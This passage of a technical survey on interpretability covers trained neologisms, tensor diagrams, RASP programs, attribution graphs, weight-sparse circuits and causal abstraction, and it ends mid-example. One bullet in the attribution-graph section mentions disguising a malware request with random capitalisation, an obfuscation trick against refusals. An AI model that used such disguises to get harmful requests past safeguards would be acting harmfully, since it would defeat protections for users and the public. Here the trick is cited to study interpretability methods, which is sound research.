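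Africa and Holmes also ran a pilot study on two smaller Qwen models that separates using a word from understanding it. They trained some words only through requests of the form "Give me a … answer", as Hewitt and colleagues had done. In 11 of 12 trials, the model couldn't reliably tell which answers showed the behaviour the word stood for. Training on direct questions, such as whether a given answer contains the behaviour, worked much better. After it, the large models recognised nearly every behaviour at least 93% of the time, even though their descriptions of the words ranged from partly right to unrelated. So a model can obey a word without recognising what it stands for, and can recognise what it stands for without being able to explain it. Hewitt concedes in the blog post that nobody knows when such descriptions work.

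### Combining words, and naming a machine's own concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect much of the benefit to come from combining new words with each other and with ordinary English. Park and colleagues saw some of this when putting "not" and "anti-" in front of their word for child-friendly answers made the answers progressively more technical. But when they used their two new words together, the score for short answers fell from 95.5% to 84.5%, and the score for child-friendly answers from 69.2% to 23.4%. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) has the explicit goal of making separately trained words work together. Unlike a notation, trained words have no rules that fix what a combination means, so people have to test each combination on the model.

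Few of these experiments involve a concept that people lack a word for. In one that does, Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma on three new words together: one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than Gemma's usual ones. No English word describes what answers of the third kind have in common, so English instructions can't easily ask for them. Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead.

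A human reader still learns nothing from it about what makes an answer probable for Gemini. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that someone can refer to a concept without understanding it. The chess study comes closer to what they want, because the grandmasters learned something from the machine. A similar test for language models would teach people a new word for one of a model's concepts, then check whether they could predict the model's behaviour better than people given only a plain English description.

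## Can tensor diagrams or programs express what a network computes?

Tensor diagrams and programming languages for transformers have exact rules for combining their parts, unlike new words trained into a model. The diagrams come from physics and show how a network's matrices connect. The programming languages are newer and describe steps that a transformer could carry out.

### Nodes, legs and contraction

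A tensor is an array of numbers. Picking out an entry takes one index for a vector, two for a matrix, and possibly more for other tensors. In the notation that Roger Penrose introduced in 1971, each tensor is a shape, or node, with one leg for every index. Joining two legs means multiplying the entries that share a value of that index and adding up the results, an operation called contraction. Joining the only leg of a vector b to the second leg of a matrix A gives

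yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼbⱼ

The first leg of A stays free, so the result has one leg and is a vector.

The formula is just as clear as a drawing here. *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (2026) has an example in which a drawing helps more:

T(i,j,k,l) = Σ A(i,j,k,δ,α) B(α,β) C(β,γ) D(δ,l,γ)

The sum runs over the four Greek indices. A reader of the formula has to search for the second α, the second β and so on, but the diagram draws each pair as a line. As in the pulley problem, this saves the reader the search. The reader can also contract the lines in any order and get the same answer, though some orders take far less work.

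### One attention head

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a residual stream of width 768, and each attention head works with vectors of 64 numbers. Three of the head's matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn 768 numbers into a query, key or value of 64. The fourth, W_O, turns 64 numbers back into 768. Write hᵢ for the stream at position i. Apart from a constant factor, the score that determines how much position i draws on position j is

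(W_Q hᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ) = hᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) hⱼ

The head converts the scores into proportions aᵢⱼ and adds this to the stream at position i:

W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_V hⱼ = (W_O W_V) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ hⱼ

In a diagram, h is a node with one leg for width and one for position. W_V and W_O attach to the width leg and the proportions attach to the position leg, so a reader can see without algebra that the two matrices can be applied before or after the proportions.

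Only the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V affect what the head does. Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K leaves all the scores unchanged. More generally, one can replace W_Q by MW_Q and W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K, where M is any invertible 64-by-64 matrix. Someone who looks for meaning in a single row of W_Q may therefore be studying an accident of training. (Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which leaves much less of this freedom in W_Q and W_K.)

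The product W_OW_V has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, six times as many as the 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 in its two factors. Because the factors are connected through only 64 dimensions, the head can read from at most 64 dimensions of the stream and write to at most 64. A diagram lets a reader treat the pair as one node and still see the line of width 64 that connects them.

Elhage and colleagues published this analysis in 2021 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using matrix algebra and informal flowcharts. Three years later, Taylor redrew it in Penrose's notation in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*. The diagrams made the result easier to see, but it had already been found without them.

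The same analysis also covers several layers. If we freeze a head's proportions at the values they take on one input, the head becomes a linear operation. Two layers with one head each, H₁ and H₂, then compute

(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁) = 1 + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁

The last term represents information that the first head moves and the second head moves again. With 12 heads in each of GPT-2's 12 layers, the expansion has 13¹² terms, or about 23 trillion, even without the MLP blocks. Each term can be written exactly, but researchers can't tell from the notation which terms matter.

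### Where the algebra stops

*Graphical tensor notation for interpretability*, the online version of Taylor's tutorial, points out that physicists developed the notation for quantum mechanics, which allows no nonlinear operations, "not even copying". Neural networks need both copying and other nonlinear operations. To show a nonlinear function, Taylor draws a bubble around the part of the diagram it acts on. The reader has to contract everything inside the bubble before applying the function.

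The bubble prevents expansion into separate terms. Suppose one head adds 3 to a neuron's input, another subtracts 5, and the neuron replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs sum to -2, so the neuron outputs 0. Applying the neuron's rule to each contribution separately and adding the results would give 3 + 0 = 3. This is a serious limitation, because the MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of the weights in each GPT-2 layer.

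A bilinear layer avoids the problem. It multiplies the stream by two different matrices, W and V, multiplies the two results together entry by entry, and then applies a third matrix. Every output is a sum of products of two inputs:

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ hᵢhⱼ

Here B is a three-legged tensor built from the three matrices. The diagram joins two of B's legs to copies of h and needs no bubble. If h is the sum of contributions p and q, the output is exactly the sum of four parts, which come from pairing p with p, p with q, q with p, and q with q.

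B is large, with about 453 million entries at width 768. Each further bilinear layer doubles the highest power of the input, so twelve layers can produce products of 4,096 factors. Attention scores still pass through a nonlinear function, and the rescaling step in each layer is also nonlinear. Bilinear layers don't help with networks already trained without them. Many current language models use layers that are close to bilinear, but they apply a nonlinear function to one of the two vectors before multiplying, so their diagrams still need a bubble.

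### Notations for architectures

Other proposals aim to describe a network's design precisely. *Named Tensor Notation* (Chiang, Rush and Barak, 2023) shows that the usual formula for attention is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the attention weights should add up to one over the queries or over the keys. A program based on the wrong reading may run without an error. In the paper's notation, every axis has a name, such as "seq" for the positions in a text, and every operation names the axis it acts on. With named axes, regrouping a product of three tensors can change the result, and the paper proves when regrouping is safe.

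Abbott's neural circuit diagrams have the same purpose, and Abbott and Zardini also used them in 2025 to derive attention algorithms that need less memory. Engineers had already written such an algorithm, FlashAttention, without the diagrams. A faster way to run attention computes the same outputs, so it doesn't help explain what a trained network has learned.

Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, applies Penrose's notation to models designed with an interpretable step, such as a layer of named concepts that the answer must depend on. Each contraction in a diagram corresponds to one function call in PyTorch, a standard programming library. Barbiero draws the main parts of Steerling-8B, a language model of this kind, and translates the drawing into 33 lines of code. The drawing clearly shows that Steerling adds each layer's result to a running stream, but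 most transformers do this.

A deeper limit of tensor diagrams is that they don't show how a component was trained or what its outputs mean. In one of Barbiero's comparisons, a sparse autoencoder's encoder and a concept bottleneck, which is trained to predict human-labelled concepts, use the same tensor operation but differ in both respects. Barbiero also notes that masking, nonlinear functions and keeping only the largest few values need ad hoc additions to the notation, and that diagrams of full-sized models become unwieldy.

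### Programs for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. A program works on whole sequences at once. Elementwise operations change each position separately, as an MLP block does. Two other operations, "select" and "aggregate", move information between positions and together act like an attention head. "Select" compares every pair of positions and records which pairs satisfy a condition. "Aggregate" then averages the values at the selected positions, or copies the value if there is only one.

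This program reverses a text:

flip = select(indices, length − indices − 1, ==)

reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)

For "hey", the indices are 0, 1, 2 and length − indices − 1 is 2, 1, 0. The first position therefore selects the last, the second selects itself, and the last selects the first. Aggregating the letters gives "yeh". RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

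A program also predicts how large a transformer the task requires. A program for reversing a sequence compiles to two layers with one head each, because the transformer needs an extra layer to compute the sequence's length. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of that size and got 99.9% accuracy on average, but only 23.1% with one layer. For sorting, the program predicted two layers, but transformers with one still reached 99.0%, apparently because they had learned to count how often each symbol occurs and build the sorted list from the counts. So a program proves that a transformer can do a task in a certain way, but a trained transformer may do it differently.

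*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into network weights. Interpretability researchers can test their methods on the compiled networks because they already know the correct explanation of each one. But these networks are unlike trained ones. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), their heads make only all-or-nothing selections, and the networks often have more layers than they need.

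### Predicting what transformers can extend

A transformer that has learned to add ten-digit numbers may fail on twenty-digit ones. Success on inputs longer than any in training is called length generalisation, and it suggests that the model has learned a general procedure. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP that forbids most arithmetic on positions, such as computing the middle of a text.

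Four of the seven tasks tested had short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a text without repeated symbols. Transformers generalized to longer inputs on all four, but not on the three tasks without short programs, which were addition, copying with repeated symbols, and parity (deciding whether the number of ones is odd).

The more convincing evidence is that Zhou and colleagues used the language to help transformers succeed at tasks they had previously failed. Ordinary addition is awkward for a transformer that writes its answer from left to right, because the first digit can depend on a carry from the rightmost digits, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. Writing the answer backwards, with labels showing which digits belong together, allows a much shorter program. On 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries, most transformers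 trained this way on more than 40 digits made no errors. Transformers that used the same labels but wrote the answer forwards failed. Parity also became learnable once the model wrote down a running result after each 1 in the input.

People already knew that backward addition was easier, but RASP-L gave a reason that also applied to other tasks. However, nobody had defined RASP-L completely, so nobody could prove that a task had no short program.

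### Proofs and exceptions

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, supplied the missing proofs with C-RASP, a variant whose programs count positions and compare the counts. We can write a C-RASP program for balanced brackets like this:

1. At each position, count the opening brackets so far, O, and the closing brackets so far, C.
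2. Mark the position as bad if C is greater than O.
3. Count the bad positions so far, N.
4. Accept the text if N = 0 and O = C at the end.

The program rejects the text ")(" because its first position has more closing brackets than opening ones, even though the totals are equal. A C-RASP program can count the ones in a string but can't test whether that count is odd, so it can't compute parity.

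Huang, Yang and colleagues proved that, under an idealised form of training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that can be expressed in C-RASP. The learner is given the right answer for every input up to length n/2 and chooses nearly the simplest transformer that fits, by a measure that penalises depth, precision and large weights. If n is large enough, that transformer is also right on inputs up to length n. This simplicity measure leaves only finitely many possible algorithms, and every wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so training on sufficiently long inputs rules out all the wrong ones. The proof describes a transformer by products of its matrices, such as the query–key product, because the separate matrices can vary without changing the algorithm.

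Real training differs from this, so the experiments matter as much as the proof. The team studied 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise). They found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalised to longer strings on the 13 but failed on the four. One failure was on a very simple memory task, deciding whether the last letter other than "e" is a "b".

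In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) went on to find an efficient procedure for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. They checked its predictions on 125 languages, training transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near perfect for languages with a program and fell sharply for the rest. These are best-case results, because the team chose the model size that did best on the longest strings and plotted the best of up to five successful runs.

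Later work also found limits to the theory. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute how long the training inputs must be for C-RASP programs in general. A computable bound exists for a fragment of C-RASP that matches transformers with fixed numerical precision, but it grows exponentially. Most of the theory covers transformers that have no position information or learn one vector per position, whereas current language models usually encode position in other ways.

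The predictions can also fail when the architecture changes. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on addition, parity and copying from models that reuse the same layers as many times as the problem requires. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that training may not easily find a short program even if one exists, because a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations together.

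### Recovering programs from trained networks

Zhou and colleagues did not claim that transformers contain the programs that predict their behaviour. Testing whether they do requires extracting a program from a trained network. Earlier attempts mostly used networks compiled by Tracr, or trained transformers that could only learn weights corresponding to a program. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) used ordinary small transformers trained in the standard way.

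Huang, Bakalova and colleagues first rewrite the whole network as a program in a new dialect, D-RASP. The translation is exact if linear operations can replace the network's rescaling steps. For each attention head, the translation multiplies the query–key product by the matrices that turn tokens into vectors. This gives a table of how strongly each token attends to each other token, which a person can read, unlike the 64 arbitrary dimensions inside the head. But the program has a separate variable for every path through the network, so its length grows exponentially with depth. The researchers then remove everything that has little effect on the output and try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library. They count the result as a success if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

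For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a text, the first step produced a program of 16,201,616 lines, and the second reduced it to three. These lines in effect count the characters and output the most frequent one. The method also automatically recovered an induction head from a network that copies texts without repeated symbols. The program covers texts of any length in the tested range, whereas a circuit usually describes one length at a time.

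| Tasks | Extended to longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | 3 did not | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | 3 did not | 0 |

The pattern supports the conjecture, but five networks extended their task and still yielded no program. Failure to extract a program therefore doesn't show that a network has none.

The line counts also understate how complex the programs are, because a single line can contain a whole learned matrix or function. In the four-line program for brackets nested up to four deep, the second line is a learned function that the researchers had to interpret by trying sample inputs. It turned out to allow another opening bracket only while fewer than four were open. A measure of description length would include the contents of that function.

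### How the two notations do on the five tests

| Test | Tensor diagrams | RASP and its dialects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed meaning | Yes for contraction; conventions vary for nonlinear steps | Yes, except for RASP-L |
| Valid rules | Yes, up to each nonlinear step | Yes, but no general check that two programs agree |
| Shorter or easier descriptions | Easier to read, but the weights remain | Much shorter for some small networks |
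| New results | Little about trained networks | Yes, about which tasks transformers extend |
| Users beyond the inventors | Many in physics, few in interpretability | Several research groups, mostly theorists |

The missing check in the second row follows from the proof about training lengths. If an algorithm could always decide whether two C-RASP programs accept the same strings, it could also be used to compute how long the training inputs must be, and no algorithm can do that. Ordinary programming languages have the same limitation and are still useful, so this is a minor fault.

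RASP's result on the fourth test is the strongest in either column, because it can be compared with other explanations of the same facts. Theorists had classified tasks by the circuits or machines needed to solve them, and Huang, Yang and colleagues found that C-RASP predicted length generalisation much better than these classifications did. The later results depended on new theorems as well as on the language, but the language gave researchers a precise measure of which procedures are simple for a transformer, and they used it to make testable predictions.

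On the fifth test, tensor diagrams have been in use longer than RASP and by more people, but not to express what a network computes. *A New Visual Notation For The Design Of Deep Neural Networks* (Kasperski, 2026) finds that there is still no standard way to draw even a network's architecture. Groups other than RASP's inventors now use its dialects to study new questions. For example, *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) applies C-RASP to the problem of checking whether a sequence of actions achieves a goal.

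Nearly all of RASP's successes involve tasks that a person could already program. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP or any other programming language. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues also think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a simple program, because its training data are so varied. They find it plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks, since language models have induction heads too. However, they have tested their method only on small networks trained for a single task.

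## How much do circuit diagrams tell us?

Researchers have drawn circuits for a commercial language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The nodes of a circuit are features or components, such as neurons and attention heads, and its edges show how information flows between them. This description doesn't establish what a reader can conclude from a single edge.

An electrical circuit diagram gives a reader enough information to calculate what the circuit will do. Suppose a 9-volt battery drives a current through a 100-ohm resistor and then a 200-ohm one. By Ohm's law, the voltage across each resistor is the current times the resistance. The current is the same in both, and the two voltages add up to 9, so the current is 9/300 = 0.03 amperes and the voltage across the second resistor is 6 volts. The reader can also calculate, without building anything, that replacing the second resistor with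 an 800-ohm one would give a current of 0.01 amperes and a voltage of 8 volts across it. This works because every symbol has a law, the laws combine, and a resistor keeps its resistance when the battery changes.

Many interpretability circuits support only weak conclusions. An edge often means only that cutting the connection makes the network worse at some task, which doesn't reveal what passes along it. Anthropic's attribution graphs are more ambitious, because their edges have numerical values that follow a mathematical rule.

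### One attribution graph, step by step

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer language model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model correctly completed the invented acronym with "DAG". To find out how, they built a graph in six steps.

**Replacing the MLP blocks.** The model's neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be useful nodes. The team therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP block at that layer and at every later one. If aₖ lists the feature activations at layer k, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer m is

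ŷₘ = D₁,ₘa₁ + D₂,ₘa₂ + … + Dₘ,ₘaₘ

where the D's are learned matrices. The largest version for this model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active at a typical token. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which left out those where the original was wrong or very confident.

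Half is too few for a reliable explanation, so the team corrects the replacement model separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error node that corrects whatever the transcoder got wrong. They also freeze the attention proportions and the rescaling factors at their values in the original model. The corrected model's output exactly matches the original's, but it would match however bad the transcoder was, because the error nodes correct any mistake. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace the computation back past them.

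**Computing the edges.** After the freezing, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the direct paths between them. The values of the edges into a feature add up to its input, and the feature is active if this input passes a threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 3, 1.5 and −0.5. Its input is 4, so it is active. Without the first edge the input would be 1 and the feature would be off.

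A reader can even use this law to prove something about addition. Suppose a feature receives one contribution p that depends on the first digit and another, q, that depends on the second. Could it be active exactly when the digits add up to 5? It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) would both pass the threshold. Regrouping the terms gives

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

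At least one bracket on the right must then pass the threshold too, so the feature will also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A network of this kind therefore needs an intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues found such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds 36 and 59 partly by using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

**Pruning.** The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. An algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output through all paths and discards the weakest. For another acronym, the team reports how much of the explanation survives:

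| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or discarded nodes.

Researchers group the remaining features by hand. They read texts that activate each feature, label it, and merge features that play the same role into a "supernode". For example, three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the word's first letter matters for an acronym, so the team merged the three into one supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

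The finished diagram has three main paths. They start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for saying each initial in the right position, and meet at features for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph holds fixed.

The graph describes the corrected replacement model, so the last step is testing it on the original model. The team reversed the sign of every feature in a box and measured the effect on the other boxes. Suppressing each word suppressed its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA", as the diagram predicts.

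### What the interventions confirm

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that some of these checks can't fail. Their method blocks knock-on effects up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. For each box, they also chose the range of layers where suppression changed the output most. They therefore rely most on what happens to the model's answers.

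Their best example by this standard is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", as well as a shortcut that bypasses "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This result would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

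Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the attribution graph and the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model. One layer after an intervention, the corrected replacement model and the original change in similar directions, but the discrepancies grow with every further layer. Unlike an electrical circuit diagram, which an engineer can follow through fifty components, an attribution graph is more trustworthy in its first few steps than in the rest.

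Part of the graph's structure also comes from the transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer, the graph doesn't show it.

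Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The failures have several causes:

- **Attention.** Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model looked there, although the older analysis of attention heads as products of matrices did.
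- **Missing features.** When someone disguised a request for malware with random capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.
- **Silence.** Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. A graph that contains only active features can't show why an inactive one stayed off.

Later work has dealt with some of this. Anthropic extended the method in 2025 to trace which features direct attention, but OpenAI researchers who reviewed the extension point out that the results are seldom simple, because many attention heads contribute. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to automate the labelling and grouping of features. The annotations are useful, but the grouping ignores where features are in the network and how they influence one another. The tests covered 15 graphs from a single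 model.

### Do the features survive a change of wording?

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. If it describes a real mechanism, a slightly reworded prompt should activate mostly the same features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five small language models.

They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with several meanings in each, and listed the 20 most active features at that word. Then they reworded the text before it, either replacing one word with a synonym or having a language model paraphrase the whole sentence. They measured the overlap between the old list A and the new list B as

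J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. For GPT-2's autoencoder, replacing a single word cut the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer, which corresponds to about eight or nine shared features out of 20. A full paraphrase cut it to 0.05, or about two.

These figures sound worse than they are, because they come from a search rather than from reworded sentences. Ladner and Althoff recorded the lowest and highest value of each activation across the rewordings, then searched the range between them for the combination with the least overlap. Perhaps no sentence produces that combination. The same goes for their most alarming example, in which biological features vanish from a sentence about culturing a sample in a laboratory. They give changing "someone" to "somebody" as a possible rewording, but the features vanished at a point found by the search.

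The results also differ a lot between networks. GPT-2's transcoder kept an overlap of 0.70 after a one-word change and 0.38 after a paraphrase, again in the worst layer. For the three newer models with transcoders, the overlap was between 0.46 and 0.56 after a one-word change and about 0.2 after a paraphrase. Ladner and Althoff did not test the cross-layer transcoders that Anthropic uses.

The paper also notes that GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed for 21% of the one-word rewordings, so the model itself may have been computing something different. In that case, the features should have changed too. It is hard to say how much this explains, since a prediction can also change when two almost equally likely tokens swap places. Measuring the overlap only for sentences whose predictions stayed the same would help show whether the description or the model is unstable.

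As a partial remedy, Ladner and Althoff retrained one of GPT-2's autoencoders to stay accurate over the whole range of activations, not only on the original sentences. This lowered their upper bound on the error by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. But the feature lists hardly became more stable. Ladner and Althoff could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay on the list. They attribute most of the remaining instability to GPT-2 itself, because the retrained autoencoder follows GPT-2 much more closely than before.

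A resistor stays a resistor when the battery changes, but we can't yet assume that the nodes of an attribution graph will carry over to the next prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections that hold for every prompt and found that the raw weights between features contain a lot of interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. For instance, the strongest connections of a feature for naming games were mostly to unrelated features. Adjusting for how often features are active together removed many of these connections, but the adjustment handles suppression badly, because a feature that suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

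### Training a network to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to avoid these problems by changing the network instead of the description. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each node in their circuits is a single neuron or a similarly small part of an attention head or the residual stream, and each edge is one nonzero weight. These circuits need no replacement model or error nodes, and *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that this design also rules out interference weights.

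To find a circuit, an algorithm removes as many nodes as it can while the model still does well on a narrow task. It removes a node by freezing it at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

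1. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value and copies it to the final position, where a positive number favours a double mark and a negative number a single one.

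The published drawing of this circuit is the closest interpretability has come to an electrical diagram. It has a symbol for multiplication, merging lines mean addition, and the weights are printed beside the edges, so a reader could compute the circuit's output by hand.

Another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict the model's mistakes. The model must close a list with either one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.2. Two opening brackets among 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, so the model correctly closes both. Among 40 tokens they give 0.05, so it should wrongly close only one. The researchers confirmed that the full model fails on long nested lists. They also got it to add an extra closing bracket by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment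 before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability, which they had not used to find the circuit, also failed on long lists.

These results are convincing, but the researchers chose the three circuits they studied closely for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of work. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. To get around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

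A small circuit can also misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication by a participant in Anthropic's fellowship programme, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No model learns this from ordinary text, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

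In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first person. The search used only sentences that named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. The search often found a circuit that did this. It failed whenever both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. The replication used different tasks from OpenAI's and set removed nodes to zero, which its author thinks may have worsened the problem. The author attributes the failures to the search, not to sparse training. A circuit's predictions are more trustworthy when researchers have confirmed them in the full model, as Gao and colleagues did with the brackets.

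### The five tests

Circuit diagrams easily pass the test on users. Two months after the original papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library and a website for exploring the graphs. Other groups have since built on the method. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, received German public funding, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to image generators. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes pictures and text, though human experts still work out the final circuit.

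The meaning of circuit diagrams is only partly fixed. Each method defines its edges exactly, but the definitions differ. An edge in Anthropic's graphs is a direct effect between features, one in OpenAI's is a single weight, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) draws edges that also include indirect effects through the original model's MLP blocks. The labels on the boxes are less reliable than the edges. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for "6 plus 9" meant "the sum ends in 5", because sums ending in 5 tended to follow it in the texts they looked at. They discovered the mistake only because they could check the feature on every two-digit sum, and nobody can check a feature about refusing requests on every possible request.

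The rules for manipulating a circuit diagram are valid for the network it describes. A weight-sparse circuit describes the trained network with some nodes frozen. An attribution graph describes a substitute network that matches the original on one prompt, so a reader can safely add up edges but not infer what would happen on a different prompt.

Both kinds of diagram have led to new findings. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, and changing them changed the rhyme. Earlier work had found signs of planning in language models, but not this mechanism. The team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The graphs for addition mostly recovered rules of thumb that other researchers had already found by studying neurons, but also showed how these rules connect.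 The circuit led Gao and colleagues to try long lists, which revealed the bracket mistake, though anyone could have discovered it by trying such lists.

The test on shorter descriptions is the hardest to judge. Nine edges are a very short description of how a network closes a string, but that network had to be trained to be sparse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single weights in sparse models can be explained, unlike those in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues call sparse circuits "a new language in which computations are simpler to express", and this seems right for their small models. For ordinary language models, the short diagrams leave out most of the computation. A fair count of the description's length would have to include the error nodes, the discarded nodes and the millions of features in the transcoder. Gao and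 colleagues also say that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Accurate circuit diagrams would then be too large for anyone to read.

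## Does causal abstraction give interpretability a common language?

An edge in one group's circuit diagram often means something different from an edge in another's, and method names are just as inconsistent. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, regret that the field lacks a common lexicon. They note that activation patching, causal tracing and interchange intervention are three names for one basic method. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose causal abstraction as a "common language". The theory defines when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network.

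### Swapping one value

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and fixes the variable at a chosen value, while the rest of the model runs as usual. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. A short algorithm is a causal model too, so the same definitions apply to both.

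*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third:

S = a + b

output = S + c

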